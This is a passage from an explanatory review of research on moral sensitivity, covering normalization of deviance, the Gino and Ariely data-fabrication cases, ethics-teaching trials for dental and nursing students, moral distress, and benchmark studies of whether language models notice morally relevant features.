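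Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She argued that people who followed the rules made a disastrous decision because their standard for an acceptable risk had moved. Her account differs from Gino and Bazerman's because the engineers noticed the erosion. They measured it, discussed it and wrote reports about it, but they compared each case with the ones they had already accepted.

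Vaughan's account has an advantage over Stapel's and Gioia's because much of it draws on documents from before the accident, when nobody had a disaster to explain. But it is a single case, and people study it because it ended badly. Engineers on other projects may accept small anomalies in the same way and turn out to be right. Researchers would also need to study those projects to show that gradual acceptance makes disasters more likely.

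The case also complicates Tenbrunsel's reading of the launch, in which the phrase "management decision" helped managers lose sight of the ethical question. If Vaughan is right, most of that change had happened over the previous five years, and by the night before the launch the managers were used to treating damaged rings as a technical matter that they had under control.

### The Gino and Ariely cases

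Francesca Gino, formerly of Harvard Business School, and Dan Ariely of Duke University are among the best-known researchers on dishonesty. Critics have found evidence of fabricated data in papers by each of them. Bazerman, who wrote papers with both, reported in 2025 that they maintained their innocence.

The two cases overlap in a 2012 paper, which claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom, because signing first brings ethics to mind. In 2020 its five authors and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the result, and FORRT records this as a failed replication. A year later, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, three behavioral scientists who write the blog Data Colada, showed that someone had fabricated the data from an experiment that Ariely had supervised at a car insurance company. They wrote in *Clusterfake* (2023)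 that they did not know for sure who had done it, but they ruled out Ariely's co-authors. The journal retracted the 2012 paper. *Clusterfake* also described a separate problem in another of the paper's studies, which used data from Gino.

That post was the first of four, each about a different paper by Gino. Harvard had already been investigating her. According to a 2024 article in The Atlantic, the university's nearly 1,300-page report found that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in the four papers. Journals retracted all of them, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

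Gino sued Harvard, and in November 2026 a federal judge ruled against her on all eight claims. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* that the judge found Harvard had a substantial basis in evidence for its decision, but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct. Later that month she asked him to reconsider the breach of contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that she argues he applied the wrong legal standard. She also disputes Harvard's finding on the most recent of the four papers, saying it relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disagreed with. Harvard's own legal claim, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset in her defense, is still pending.

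The allegations now extend to other papers. In November 2026, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, in *Data Falsificada #5*, described what they consider evidence of fraud in a fifth paper with Gino as an author, a 2011 article on leadership. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that two months earlier, a journal had retracted a 2002 paper by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch on deadlines and procrastination. Other researchers had failed to replicate one of its studies, and Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, then examined the original files and found signs of tampering. Ariely said his records and memory of the experiments are insufficient to explain the anomalies, according to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026).

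### Which findings are affected

Neither of those last two papers is about noticing ethical issues, and the jar studies are not among the four papers in Harvard's findings. Knowing who collected the data for each study helps show how far the problem extends. The Many Co-Authors project asked this of the people who had published with Gino, and the table gives their answers for papers on ethical recognition or related processes.

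| Finding | Studies with Gino involved in data collection | Present standing |
|---|---|---|
| Observers accept misconduct that grows slowly (2009) | 4 of 4 | Replication failed, and Bazerman no longer stands by it |
| People judge an act less harshly if it turns out harmless or the victim is unidentified (2010) | 5 of 5 | Replication failed, and Bazerman no longer stands by it |
| Cheating leads to moral disengagement and forgetting of moral rules (2011) | 4 of 4 | Replication failed, and Bazerman no longer stands by it |
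| Signing first makes people more honest (2012) | 2 of 3 | Retracted, and replication failed |
| Advisers recommend a fund with impossibly steady returns (2015) | 0 of 1 | Not affected |
| Memories of one's own unethical acts fade (2016) | 3 of 9 | Needs confirmation by other researchers |

Gino's involvement in a study does not show that its data are false, but Bazerman reports that he never had the raw data for the 2010 and 2011 papers, so he could not check them. The replications are more informative because their results do not depend on whether the original researchers were honest. The preregistered main analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not support the original finding that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems.

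The failed replication of the 2011 paper weakens the evidence for both sides of the dispute over fading and excuses. The paper had seemed to show that people who cheat loosen their standards afterwards, as the theory of moral disengagement predicts, and also that they forget moral rules, which is closer to fading. Evidence for disengagement from other laboratories remains, including the work by Welsh and his colleagues. But that team drew its idea about concentrating on bad outcomes partly from a different 2011 paper, by Gino and Joshua Margolis, and Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five of the team's studies.

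A well-known finding about moral reminders also failed to replicate. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported that people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a set of number puzzles than people who had recalled ten books. When cheating was possible, the commandments group claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than the books group. For the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people in total. In the main analysis, the commandments group claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the books group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A brief religious reminder therefore seems to do little to reduce cheating. The replication does not show why the original result differed, and it did not test stronger reminders, such as telling someone exactly whom a choice will hurt.

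Most of the research on moral sensitivity does not involve either of them, including Rest's model, the dental test, the work on moral intensity, the questionnaires on moral attentiveness and moral identity, and the experiments on fines and decision frames. This work has the ordinary weaknesses of small samples, self-report and cues in the questions. Honest research can also fail to replicate. Nobody has accused the researchers who found more lying under an eight-second time limit of inventing data, but two larger studies found almost no effect.

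## Whether moral sensitivity can be taught

Many ethics courses give students a dilemma and ask them to resolve it. This gives them practice in judgment but not in noticing ethical issues, because the teacher has already found the issue for them. A course in moral sensitivity has to have students find the issues themselves. They get a case in which nobody has pointed out the issues, say what they would do, and then learn what they missed.

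### A dental curriculum

At the University of Minnesota, Bebeau and her colleagues taught dental ethics to the classes of 1985 to 2000 in a 45-hour program spread over four years. Students began by writing about what society and the profession expect of a dentist. They heard about exemplary dentists, and some classes met dentists whom the licensing board had disciplined. In some years, up to 30% of the class complained in course evaluations, for example that the professor was "imposing her values on us".

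The part that trained noticing used the recorded cases of the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, in which the student takes over as the dentist. Raters looked only for signs that the student recognized the issues, and did not mark anyone down for a clumsy reply or a poor solution. Students also assessed their own work and got personal feedback, some of it from respected practicing dentists. Later they worked through eight harder cases. For each, they planned a difficult conversation, tried it out on a classmate and wrote it up, and they could revise it after criticism.

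Such feedback might help Nora, the nursing student who wanted to tell an elderly patient the truth but missed four other issues. If she compared her answer with the list of issues, she would see that she never asked whether the man understood the form. She might ask in the next case, but she might still forget on a real ward with three patients waiting.

Bebeau's results are strongest for judgment. Among 1,207 students, the share who consistently preferred arguments based on moral ideals rose from 42% at entry to 59% at graduation. In 2000 and from 2003 to 2007, the school cut back the teaching in the third and fourth years. Students who missed it graduated with scores like those of entering students, and some had declined. This is better evidence that the teaching worked than the original rise, because if students improved just by growing older, they should have improved in those years too.

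The evidence is weaker for sensitivity. Students took tests of judgment and professional identity at entry and graduation, but they took the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test only once, in their third year, so it can't be used to measure how much they improved. Bebeau also reports that the disciplined dentists who fell short on one of Rest's components did significantly better after an individual course on it. But people picked for low scores tend to score higher the next time even without teaching, and she describes no untaught group for comparison.

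### Why better judgment may not help

Suppose the woman selling her bicycle takes an evening class on business ethics, where she argues well that sellers must disclose defects. A week later she sells the bicycle without thinking about the faulty brake. What she learned was correct, but someone in class had always mentioned the defect first, so she hadn't practised noticing one herself.

Learning about ethics could help people notice ethical issues by giving them concepts for recognizing them. A student who has studied informed consent may be quicker to see something wrong when a relative says, "just get him to sign." Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, similarly predicted that courses covering rules and standards would improve moral sensitivity more than courses that did not.

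They tested this and ten other hypotheses on 75 results from 30 studies of courses in responsible research, which covered subjects such as authorship and the use of data. They looked separately at five outcomes: knowledge, attitudes, sensitivity, judgment and behavior. Discussing and applying ethical standards helped with knowledge, but courses that succeeded on the other outcomes tended not to cover standards. Courses worked best when students were emotionally involved in thinking about how to deal with a problem. Mainly intellectual discussion of cases was significantly less effective.

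The courses compared also differed in other ways, so these comparisons do not show that removing the rules from a course would improve it. The results are also split among five outcomes, with an average of only 15 for each. Still, *Academic integrity across educational levels*, a 2026 study of students in four European countries, similarly found that practical training was generally more effective than courses devoted to integrity, though it studied students' conduct rather than what they noticed.

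An earlier meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues (2017) shows why the outcomes need to be considered separately. According to Katsarov and colleagues, it found average gains of 0.78 standard deviations in knowledge, 0.39 in moral reasoning and 0.25 in moral judgment. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.78 would take an average student past about 78% of untrained students, and a gain of 0.25 past about 60%. Courses under eight hours also seemed to work better than courses of 16 hours or more (0.61 against 0.39). Katsarov and colleagues suspect that many short courses only tested knowledge, which is easier to improve. They quote a question about what is "NOT considered a contribution to a paper", from research by Melcer and colleagues on a story-based video game about research ethics. A student could learn the answer and still not notice when a colleague leaves a deserving assistant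 off the list of authors.

Evidence from business courses is even weaker. People who have studied more business ethics score higher on moral attentiveness, but they may have chosen those courses because they were already interested in ethics.

### When students have to find the issues themselves

Two studies in Jordan's review tested students before and after a course by scoring answers the students wrote themselves. In Finland, Myyry and Helkama gave 50 students the case about placing a child in foster care, then gave it to them again three to five months later, after an ethics course. Their average score did not change, and 22% of them did worse. Scores in a comparison group fell significantly, which could mean the course prevented a decline. But that group had only six students, and people who get the same case twice may write less the second time.

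Clarkeburn gave her test about genetically modified animals to third-year science students, half of whom took an ethics course. At least three weeks after the course, both groups named more issues than before, but the taught students named no more on average than the untaught students. The test asks for only three issues or questions, which left little room for a difference. The taught students improved more on her overall score, which also reflects how well a student understands the problem. However, many untaught students' scores also rose or fell, so the score is not very stable.

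Other results are more favorable. Lind and two colleagues found in 1996 that teaching media ethics increased sensitivity. People who had taken a course on multicultural issues and ethics also did better on the Racial Ethical Sensitivity Test, although they may have been more alert to racism before they enrolled. These studies suggest that teaching sometimes helps people notice ethical issues, but the studies are too few and too different to show how much it helps.

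### Trials with nursing students

Nursing has many more trials. *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity in nursing* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 21 studies of undergraduates, with 30 to 344 students in each. Most came from Turkey, Iran and China. The studies were too varied to combine in a meta-analysis, so the review gives no average effect. Sixteen of the 21 reported a gain. Only five assigned students to groups at random.

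| What the course consisted of | Length | Students | Self-rated sensitivity, compared with the other group | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures, discussion and case studies | 4 weeks | 50 | No difference | End of course |
| Discussing or reflecting on dilemmas | 4 weeks | 74 | Higher | 3 months later |
| Scenarios, role play and films | 8 weeks | 100 | No difference | End of course |
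| Learning to speak up for patients | 11 weeks | 80 | Higher | End of course |
| Role play and mock trials | 18 weeks | 344 | Higher | End of course |

The trial with a follow-up is *Problem-based learning versus reflective practice on nursing students' moral sensitivity* (Zia, Sabeghi and Mahmoudirad, 2023). Its students had only four two-hour sessions. Three months later, they still rated their own moral sensitivity higher than the control group rated theirs, though part of the gain had faded. Four of the non-randomized studies also followed up with students, but none for longer than two months.

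Shi and colleagues conclude that role play, simulation and other active methods work better than lectures. Active methods succeeded in 13 of 16 studies, and mainly lecture-based courses succeeded in three of the other five. This difference could easily be due to chance. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. In one, students who did role play scored higher than those who had lectures, both immediately and two months later. In another, debates did no better than lectures.

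*The impact of an AI-focused ethics education program* (Abuadas, Albikawi and Rayani, 2025) appeared too late for the review, but it allows an estimate of the size of the effect. The researchers taught nursing students about the ethics of generative AI. Students who took the course averaged 74.33 for moral sensitivity and the control group averaged 60.26, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The researchers did not assign the students at random, so part of that difference could have existed before the course.

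Teaching working nurses may be harder. In a study by Choe, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Effect of Ethics Seminar on Moral Sensitivity and Ethical Behavior*, 17 nurses attended a two-hour seminar once a month for six months. They did not become significantly more sensitive (p = .314), but their average score for unethical behavior fell from 12.59 to 9.47. The seminar may have improved their conduct in some other way, or the group may have been too small to show a modest gain in sensitivity. The nurses may also have learned to give better answers about their behavior.

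### Learning to notice or learning to answer

All 21 studies in the nursing review measured sensitivity by questionnaire, so higher scores may not mean that students notice more ethical issues. After eight hours on patients' rights, a student knows how a good nurse would respond to a statement about honesty. If she circles 7 instead of 5, she may have become more alert, or she may have learned which answer her teachers want. Scores also rose after courses as varied as spiritual care, other cultures and speaking up for patients, which adds to the doubt. These courses might make a nurse more observant, but they might also just make her feel more caring when she fills in the form.

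Participants' impressions after a course are even weaker evidence. In *Exploring the perceived benefits of ethics education for laboratory professionals*, one staff member said the training helped by "Bringing ethics to the front of my mind". It probably did for a while, but that person could not know which issues they were still missing.

Seven of the 21 nursing studies had no control group, so their gains could come from clinical experience or from seeing the questionnaire twice. The review is also inconsistent about one study, reporting that students on a game-based course scored higher than a control group but listing the study as having 30 students and no control group.

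Publication bias may exaggerate the success rate further. Researchers are more likely to publish a study of a course that worked, and Shi and colleagues excluded theses and conference papers, which may report some of the failures. The five null results show that some failures do reach journals.

The largest gap is transfer, or whether people use what they learned in situations that nobody has labeled as ethical. Students who have just finished an ethics course know what a questionnaire on moral sensitivity is about, but when they are changing a dressing six months later, their attention will be on the task. Dental schools recognize a related problem. In *The status of ethics teaching and learning in US dental schools*, respondents wanted ethics teaching to continue into the years when students treat patients. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* (2023) cites Michael Kalichman's view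 that we don't know whether such training works.

### Changing the setting instead

Hinting that a situation raises an ethical issue spoils a test of whether people notice it, but such hints can be useful at work. When Maxwell and colleagues asked educators about the ethics of a short film, nearly all of them identified the main issue. People who might miss such an issue on a busy day can often find it when asked. A checklist gives them that prompt each time they use it, even years after they have forgotten an ethics course.

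Specific questions would probably help more than general ones. Few of those educators thought about needing enough evidence before reporting abuse, so a form could include a question about the evidence. Similarly, Maya's phone company could require staff to enter the total yearly cost to customers before they approve a change.

Lists can also make people notice less. Gioia's two cues for recalls at Ford worked like a checklist, and when a file showed neither, he felt he had finished and moved on. A question about whether the fault could kill someone might have stopped him, but whoever writes a checklist has to guess in advance what people will miss.

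A pause is more likely to help if it comes with such a question. People told only to take their time, as in Kern and Chugh's experiment, may think about something other than the ethics of the plan.

Some organizations could give one person the job of raising ethical questions. Gioia's colleagues at Ford wondered why he had bothered to bring up the Pinto, but they wouldn't have wondered if raising such issues had been his job. A person in that role would also have less reason to keep quiet for the sake of a bonus or a deadline. But colleagues may then leave ethics to the specialist, who sees only the cases they pass on. Maya, for example, would have had no reason to pass on a list of software changes.

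Reminders at the moment of choice have had mixed results. Recalling the Ten Commandments did little to reduce cheating in the large replication, but an ethics-related commercial may have reduced lying in the experiment by Rees and colleagues. In one of the nursing trials, 40 students received messages about ethics on their phones for a month, while another 40 took an interactive class. Both groups rated themselves as more sensitive afterwards. This could mean that phone messages are an easy way to teach people to notice ethical issues, or that the questionnaire is easy to influence.

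None of these studies compared a course with a change to the workplace. A fair trial could compare three groups of students. One would have taken an ethics course six months earlier, one would have taken no course but would find a card on the trolley that reads "Who can hear you?", and one would have neither. Students would be told that the exercise is about changing a dressing, but each would also have to ask a patient about a sensitive diagnosis while a visitor sits within earshot. Observers would record who draws the curtain, lowers their voice or asks the visitor to step outside. If 40% of the third group did at least one of these, about 170 students per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%.

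The card might do better than the course in that trial and still be less useful, because it covers only one issue. A student who learned to look for what a patient needs might also notice the missing hearing aid. But training can fade quickly if the workplace discourages it. Bebeau warns that students learn from what colleagues and teachers do, and that people are less likely to follow a rule if they believe everyone breaks it.

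### Moral distress

People who notice more ethical issues may also suffer more. Nurses experience moral distress when they believe they know the right thing to do but cannot do it, for instance because the ward is short-staffed or a doctor has decided otherwise. Such situations seem common. Shi and colleagues cite research in which 46.7% of intensive-care nurses reported facing ethical dilemmas and 35.7% reported difficulty resolving them.

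Zhao and colleagues nevertheless state that increasing moral sensitivity can effectively relieve moral distress. Their meta-analysis measured how sensitive nurses are, so it does not test this claim. The claim could be true if sensitive nurses notice problems earlier, when talking to the family or the doctor can still resolve them. *Educational Strategies for Managing Moral Distress in Student Nurses* (2025) reviews ways to help students cope, but it includes trials whose listed outcome is moral sensitivity, such as the one on speaking up for patients. Unless greater sensitivity reliably reduces distress, a rise in sensitivity does not show that distress fell.

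Training could help patients and still make a nurse's work harder. Suppose a nurse meets 50 situations a month in which a patient's privacy or consent is at risk. She notices ten and can put eight of them right, but the other two trouble her. After training she notices 45 and can still put 80% of them right. Now 36 patients benefit instead of eight, but she is troubled by nine problems she could not fix instead of two.

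Comparing questionnaire scores would not settle whether this happens. Lützén's questionnaire on moral sensitivity includes statements about experiencing moral conflict, so nurses who often experience such conflict could score high on both sensitivity and distress even if they were no better at noticing ethical issues. Distress may also change what people notice. A nurse who cannot act on what she sees might stop worrying to protect herself, as Gioia did at Ford, and then notice less, which would undo the effect of the training.

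Nurses who rate their workplace's ethical climate more highly tend to report less moral distress, although this may be partly because unhappy nurses judge their workplace more harshly. If a better climate does reduce distress, a hospital that trains nurses to notice more ethical problems should also make it easier for them to act, such as by letting them delay a procedure until the patient understands it. In the example, the nurse would have to resolve 43 of the 45 problems, or about 96%, to go home with only two unresolved again.

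## Whether language models pick out what matters morally

Many people now take personal and professional problems to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A good adviser would point out an ethical issue that the person asking had missed. Researchers have mostly tested for this ability with vignettes, short written cases like those used to test dentists and teachers. Most of the vignettes given to models make the ethical issue hard to overlook.

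*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate how well language models handle ethics. The vast majority used ready-made cases that highlight whatever is morally relevant. In a typical case, Emma reviews technology for a large audience and finds a company's new product "subpar and potentially harmful to users". The model has to decide whether she should criticize it publicly, which might damage the company's reputation, or stay silent to keep a good relationship. A model can name the harm, the company's interest and the conflict between them just by rewording the case.

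*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways vignettes produce this effect. Writers keep only the facts that plainly matter. They use words that signal what is at stake, such as "steal", "lie" and "save". They present the situation as a dilemma, and they cut details such as the weather that might attract attention without being relevant. Finally, readers expect people to mention things for a reason, so they can assume that whatever is in the case is important. Maya, the phone company employee, had none of this help when she came to the rounding rule in her list of 30 software changes.

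### Twelve published cases and twelve new ones

Kilov and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and early 2025. For each case, each model named up to five morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, recommended an action and listed any further information needed. Lay people answered the same questions. Several hundred other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

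The first experiment used 12 published cases, including Emma's and the famous one about Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug he cannot afford. Four of the six models beat the lay people at naming the relevant features. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites the study as evidence that models can match or exceed people under favorable conditions. The cases may also have been in the models' training data, which would have made the task easier for them.

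For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection and used GPT-4o to remove the moral wording and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. It has rained, a train passes, and boxes and bags cover the floors. The three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never uses the word "neglect", so the reader has to work out that the children may need help.

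The researchers gave each model a score, β, based on how often people preferred its answers, with the lay people's answers set at 0. The chance that people prefer a model's answer to a lay person's is 1/(1 + e^−β). On the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of −0.35 for naming the relevant features, so that chance was 1/(1 + e^0.35), or about 41%. The table converts the other significant scores in the same way.

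| Model | Published cases: comparisons won | New cases: comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than the lay people at weighting the features in the new cases. No model was clearly better or worse than the lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This pattern fits Rest's distinction between sensitivity and judgment, since some models apparently reasoned adequately about the features they named but named the wrong ones.

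The human answers were not typical, however. Each case in the first experiment had four to six lay answers, and the researchers picked the best one, favoring extensive and persuasive reasons. They chose answers the same way in the second experiment, so this selection cannot explain why the models did worse there. Claude's 41% is therefore its success rate against roughly the best of five people, and it might have beaten an average person.

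The drop could still have causes other than the clutter and neutral wording. The second experiment used different stories, different lay writers and different raters, most of whom lived in Britain instead of North America. GPT-4o also rewrote the stories, which may have improved its own results. A cleaner comparison would give the same models both versions of each story.

It is also unclear how well the raters could recognize a good answer. Professional philosophers answered the new cases too, and the raters did not prefer their answers to the lay people's on any task. Philosophers may be no better at noticing what matters, or lay raters may not value what philosophers notice. On average, 73% of raters agreed with the majority on which answer was better, compared with the roughly 64% expected if the eight or nine raters per comparison had chosen at random.

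### A thousand cases with clutter added

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), by four of the same researchers and one new colleague, introduces a test that doesn't need raters. The researchers reasoned that a model that recognizes what matters in a case should name the same features after someone adds irrelevant material. The test checks for this consistency, so nobody has to decide which features are the right ones. Called MORPH-1K, it has 1,000 cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote to cover concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from family life to public institutions.

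The researchers added three kinds of clutter. Some prompts began with a short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story, some contained an unrelated earlier chat, and others had extra details in the case itself. In one case, Anika's family meets every New Year to divide up the care of elderly relatives, and she would rather pay an agency. The cluttered version adds that a clock ticks, a spoon taps a glass and Anika works as a nurse. Two experts checked 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But a nurse's training arguably affects what she owes her relatives, so even here, deciding what counts as clutter takes some moral judgment.

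To compare two answers, the researchers used a separate program to convert each feature into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. For each feature in one answer, the researchers took the highest similarity to any feature in the other, then averaged these figures. They then repeated the process with the answers swapped.

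Suppose a model's answer to the plain version of Anika's case names two features: the same women always do the unpaid work, and the family has a tradition to uphold. Its answer to the cluttered version rewords both and adds that Anika is a nurse. If the two shared features have similarity scores of 0.90 and 0.84, matching the plain answer's features to the cluttered answer's gives an average of 0.87. Matching in the other direction adds the nursing feature, which has no good match in the plain answer. If its highest similarity score is 0.57, the average falls to 0.77.

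Even answers about unrelated cases are somewhat similar, because they are all lists of moral considerations. The researchers measured this similarity for each model on 500 pairs of unrelated cases and used the model's average as its floor. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. Answers to plain and cluttered versions of the same case had average similarity scores between 0.80 and 0.86, and each model scored at least about 0.16 above its own floor. The eight models, all released between February and April 2026, included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A much smaller 2024 model scored near or below the floor in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect a failure.

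Kilov and colleagues warn that a model producing stock answers would also pass, because its answers would not change. The floors offer some protection, because a model that gave nearly the same list for every case would also give matching answers to unrelated cases, and so would not score much above its own floor. But they don't help when a model overlooks the same important consideration in both versions. For example, a model that never mentioned the burden on the women in Anika's family could get a perfect score for consistency.

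An average can also hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model names ten features in the plain version, each with a match of 0.87 in the cluttered one. If the clutter makes it drop the most important feature, whose next-best match is 0.60, the average falls only to 0.84. In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and type of clutter, the clutter changed the number of features listed. The researchers think the models mostly divided the same content into features differently, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect real changes.

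These results are more encouraging than those of the 2025 experiment, but the two do not necessarily conflict. The 2025 experiment both added irrelevant details and removed moral wording. MORPH-1K uses cases selected partly for their moral vocabulary and keeps their original wording. Anika's case ends by asking whether respecting family structures is "an obligation in itself" or whether loyalty can mean revising old roles, so the model can still find the main considerations in the last sentence. MORPH-1K is good evidence that irrelevant material does not much distract large models from early 2026 when the ethical issue is spelled out. Testing whether those models would do as well on a case like Ethan's would require neutrally worded cases.

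### Moods, relatives and hard choices

A model can name the same features in two versions of a case and still judge the versions differently. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested judgment by placing emotional stories, and in some tests pictures, before questions about right and wrong. The stories, later reused in MORPH-1K, included a picnic in the park and an encounter with a foul-smelling drunk.

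Each question in one set had a clearly better answer, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. Adding an unpleasant story lowered the probability of the better answer by about 30 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Most of that drop came from adding any story at all, because across the models tested, an unpleasant story lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than a neutral one did. Emotional tone mattered much more in another set of questions, about other people's behavior. Gemma 3 4B, also a small model, was 53 percentage points more likely to call an act wrong with an unpleasant story than with a neutral one.

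Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering made little difference either, and its reasoning suggests why. In a case about a roommate, it wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" after the earlier experience. It was apparently predicting what someone in that mood would do rather than working out what they should do.

Three of the four models in the main tests had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. The effects were smaller in the fourth model, GPT-4.1, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to more powerful models. Larger models may still be sensitive to presentation in other ways. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), minor rewording had little effect, but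 models assigned blame differently when a story was told from a different point of view or when they were told to give their verdict and explanation in a different order.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed morally relevant facts in 302 dilemmas and gave the dilemmas to 22 models, ranging from older open models to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They spelled out the benefit of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into relatives. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke the rule.

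The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Like the models, people became more willing to break a rule when the dilemmas were changed. Their answers shifted most when the victims were relatives (12 points). Spelling out the benefit shifted people's answers by 8 points, but for most models it had the largest effect of any change. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did.

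The effect of spelling out benefits may involve noticing. In one dilemma, killing a gang leader is the only way to save hostages, so adding that it would "prevent greater loss of life" tells the model almost nothing new. If the model had already taken the hostages' lives fully into account, the added words should have changed little. They may have helped it recognize a consideration, or they may have hinted at which answer the writer wanted.

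Recognizing a moral conflict is another part of sensitivity. *Crocodile Tears*, by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, reports an experiment run at Harvard in April 2025 that tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15 times each. The models made three kinds of choice and rated how hard each was. A "taboo" trade-off is between a sacred value, such as workers' safety, and an ordinary one, such as profit. A "tragic" trade-off is between two sacred values, such as workers' safety and environmental protection. A "routine" trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute.

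| Trade-off | Average difficulty | Chose option 1 | Undecided | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |

Like people, the models rated the tragic choices as much harder than the taboo ones. But they nearly always chose the same option in a tragic choice, while people split about evenly. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, because the models reported difficulty but their choices showed little sign of it. They suggest that the models may not have recognized the choices as tragic.

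The data don't fully support this interpretation. Fifteen runs of one model are more like one person answering 15 times than like 15 people answering once, and someone can find a choice painful and still make it the same way every time. In both tragic cases, option 1 also dealt with an immediate danger to life (unsafe work or flooding), which is a sensible reason to choose it. The order of the options may have mattered too, since the models chose option 1 far more often than option 2 even in routine trade-offs. The experiment shows that these models distinguished easy moral choices from hard ones. But they also answered questions about how each option related to sacred values, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have raised those values unprompted.

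### Noticing without a question

Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing models with unfiltered information instead of curated cases, and judging the quality and consistency of their reasoning instead of whether they reach an approved verdict. They also want to test whether people can steer a model toward a different ethical framework, since reasonable people disagree about ethics. Sauter and Schirmer cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, which calls for tests of how models respond to the many moral and non-moral factors that can affect a decision.

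Even with more realistic cases, a prompt that mentions ethics would still cue models to look for moral issues. The MORPH-1K prompt contains the question, "What are the morally relevant features in the following story?" The instructions in the 2025 experiment also mentioned that models would answer questions about a story's moral aspects. In Narvaez's terms, both test interpretation rather than perception, because the prompt already signals that the story raises moral issues.

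Maya could ask a model which of her 30 changes raise ethical concerns. If it mentions the rounding rule, it has shown that it can find the problem when told to look. She could instead ask for a summary of the changes for her manager. If the model adds that the rounding rule conflicts with the contracts, which promise billing by the second, it has noticed the problem without being asked to look for one. This would be more useful to Maya, who does not know that she has a reason to ask about ethics.

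Several studies from 2026 come closer to this second kind of test. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose and book an outing for a customer. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and older ones such as GPT-4.1. The customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals. The options included harmless ones, such as a flamenco show, and a bullfight, whose listing the researchers had written to fit the request best.

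Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harm to animals 64.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 19% of the time. Picking at random would have avoided it 65% of the time, and no model did better than that. Chance is a misleading standard here, though, because a model that ignored animals and always booked the closest match to the customer's request would score near 0. Claude's result may therefore mean that it often rejected the closest match because it would harm animals. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't separate disregard for animals from an effort to give customers what they asked for.

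In a second version, the instructions said the travel company favors trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" they affect. Harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. Most of the models could therefore tell which outings harm animals when the prompt made this relevant. Without that cue, a model may not have thought about the bull, or it may have considered it and decided that the customer's wishes came first. The score cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the final booking.

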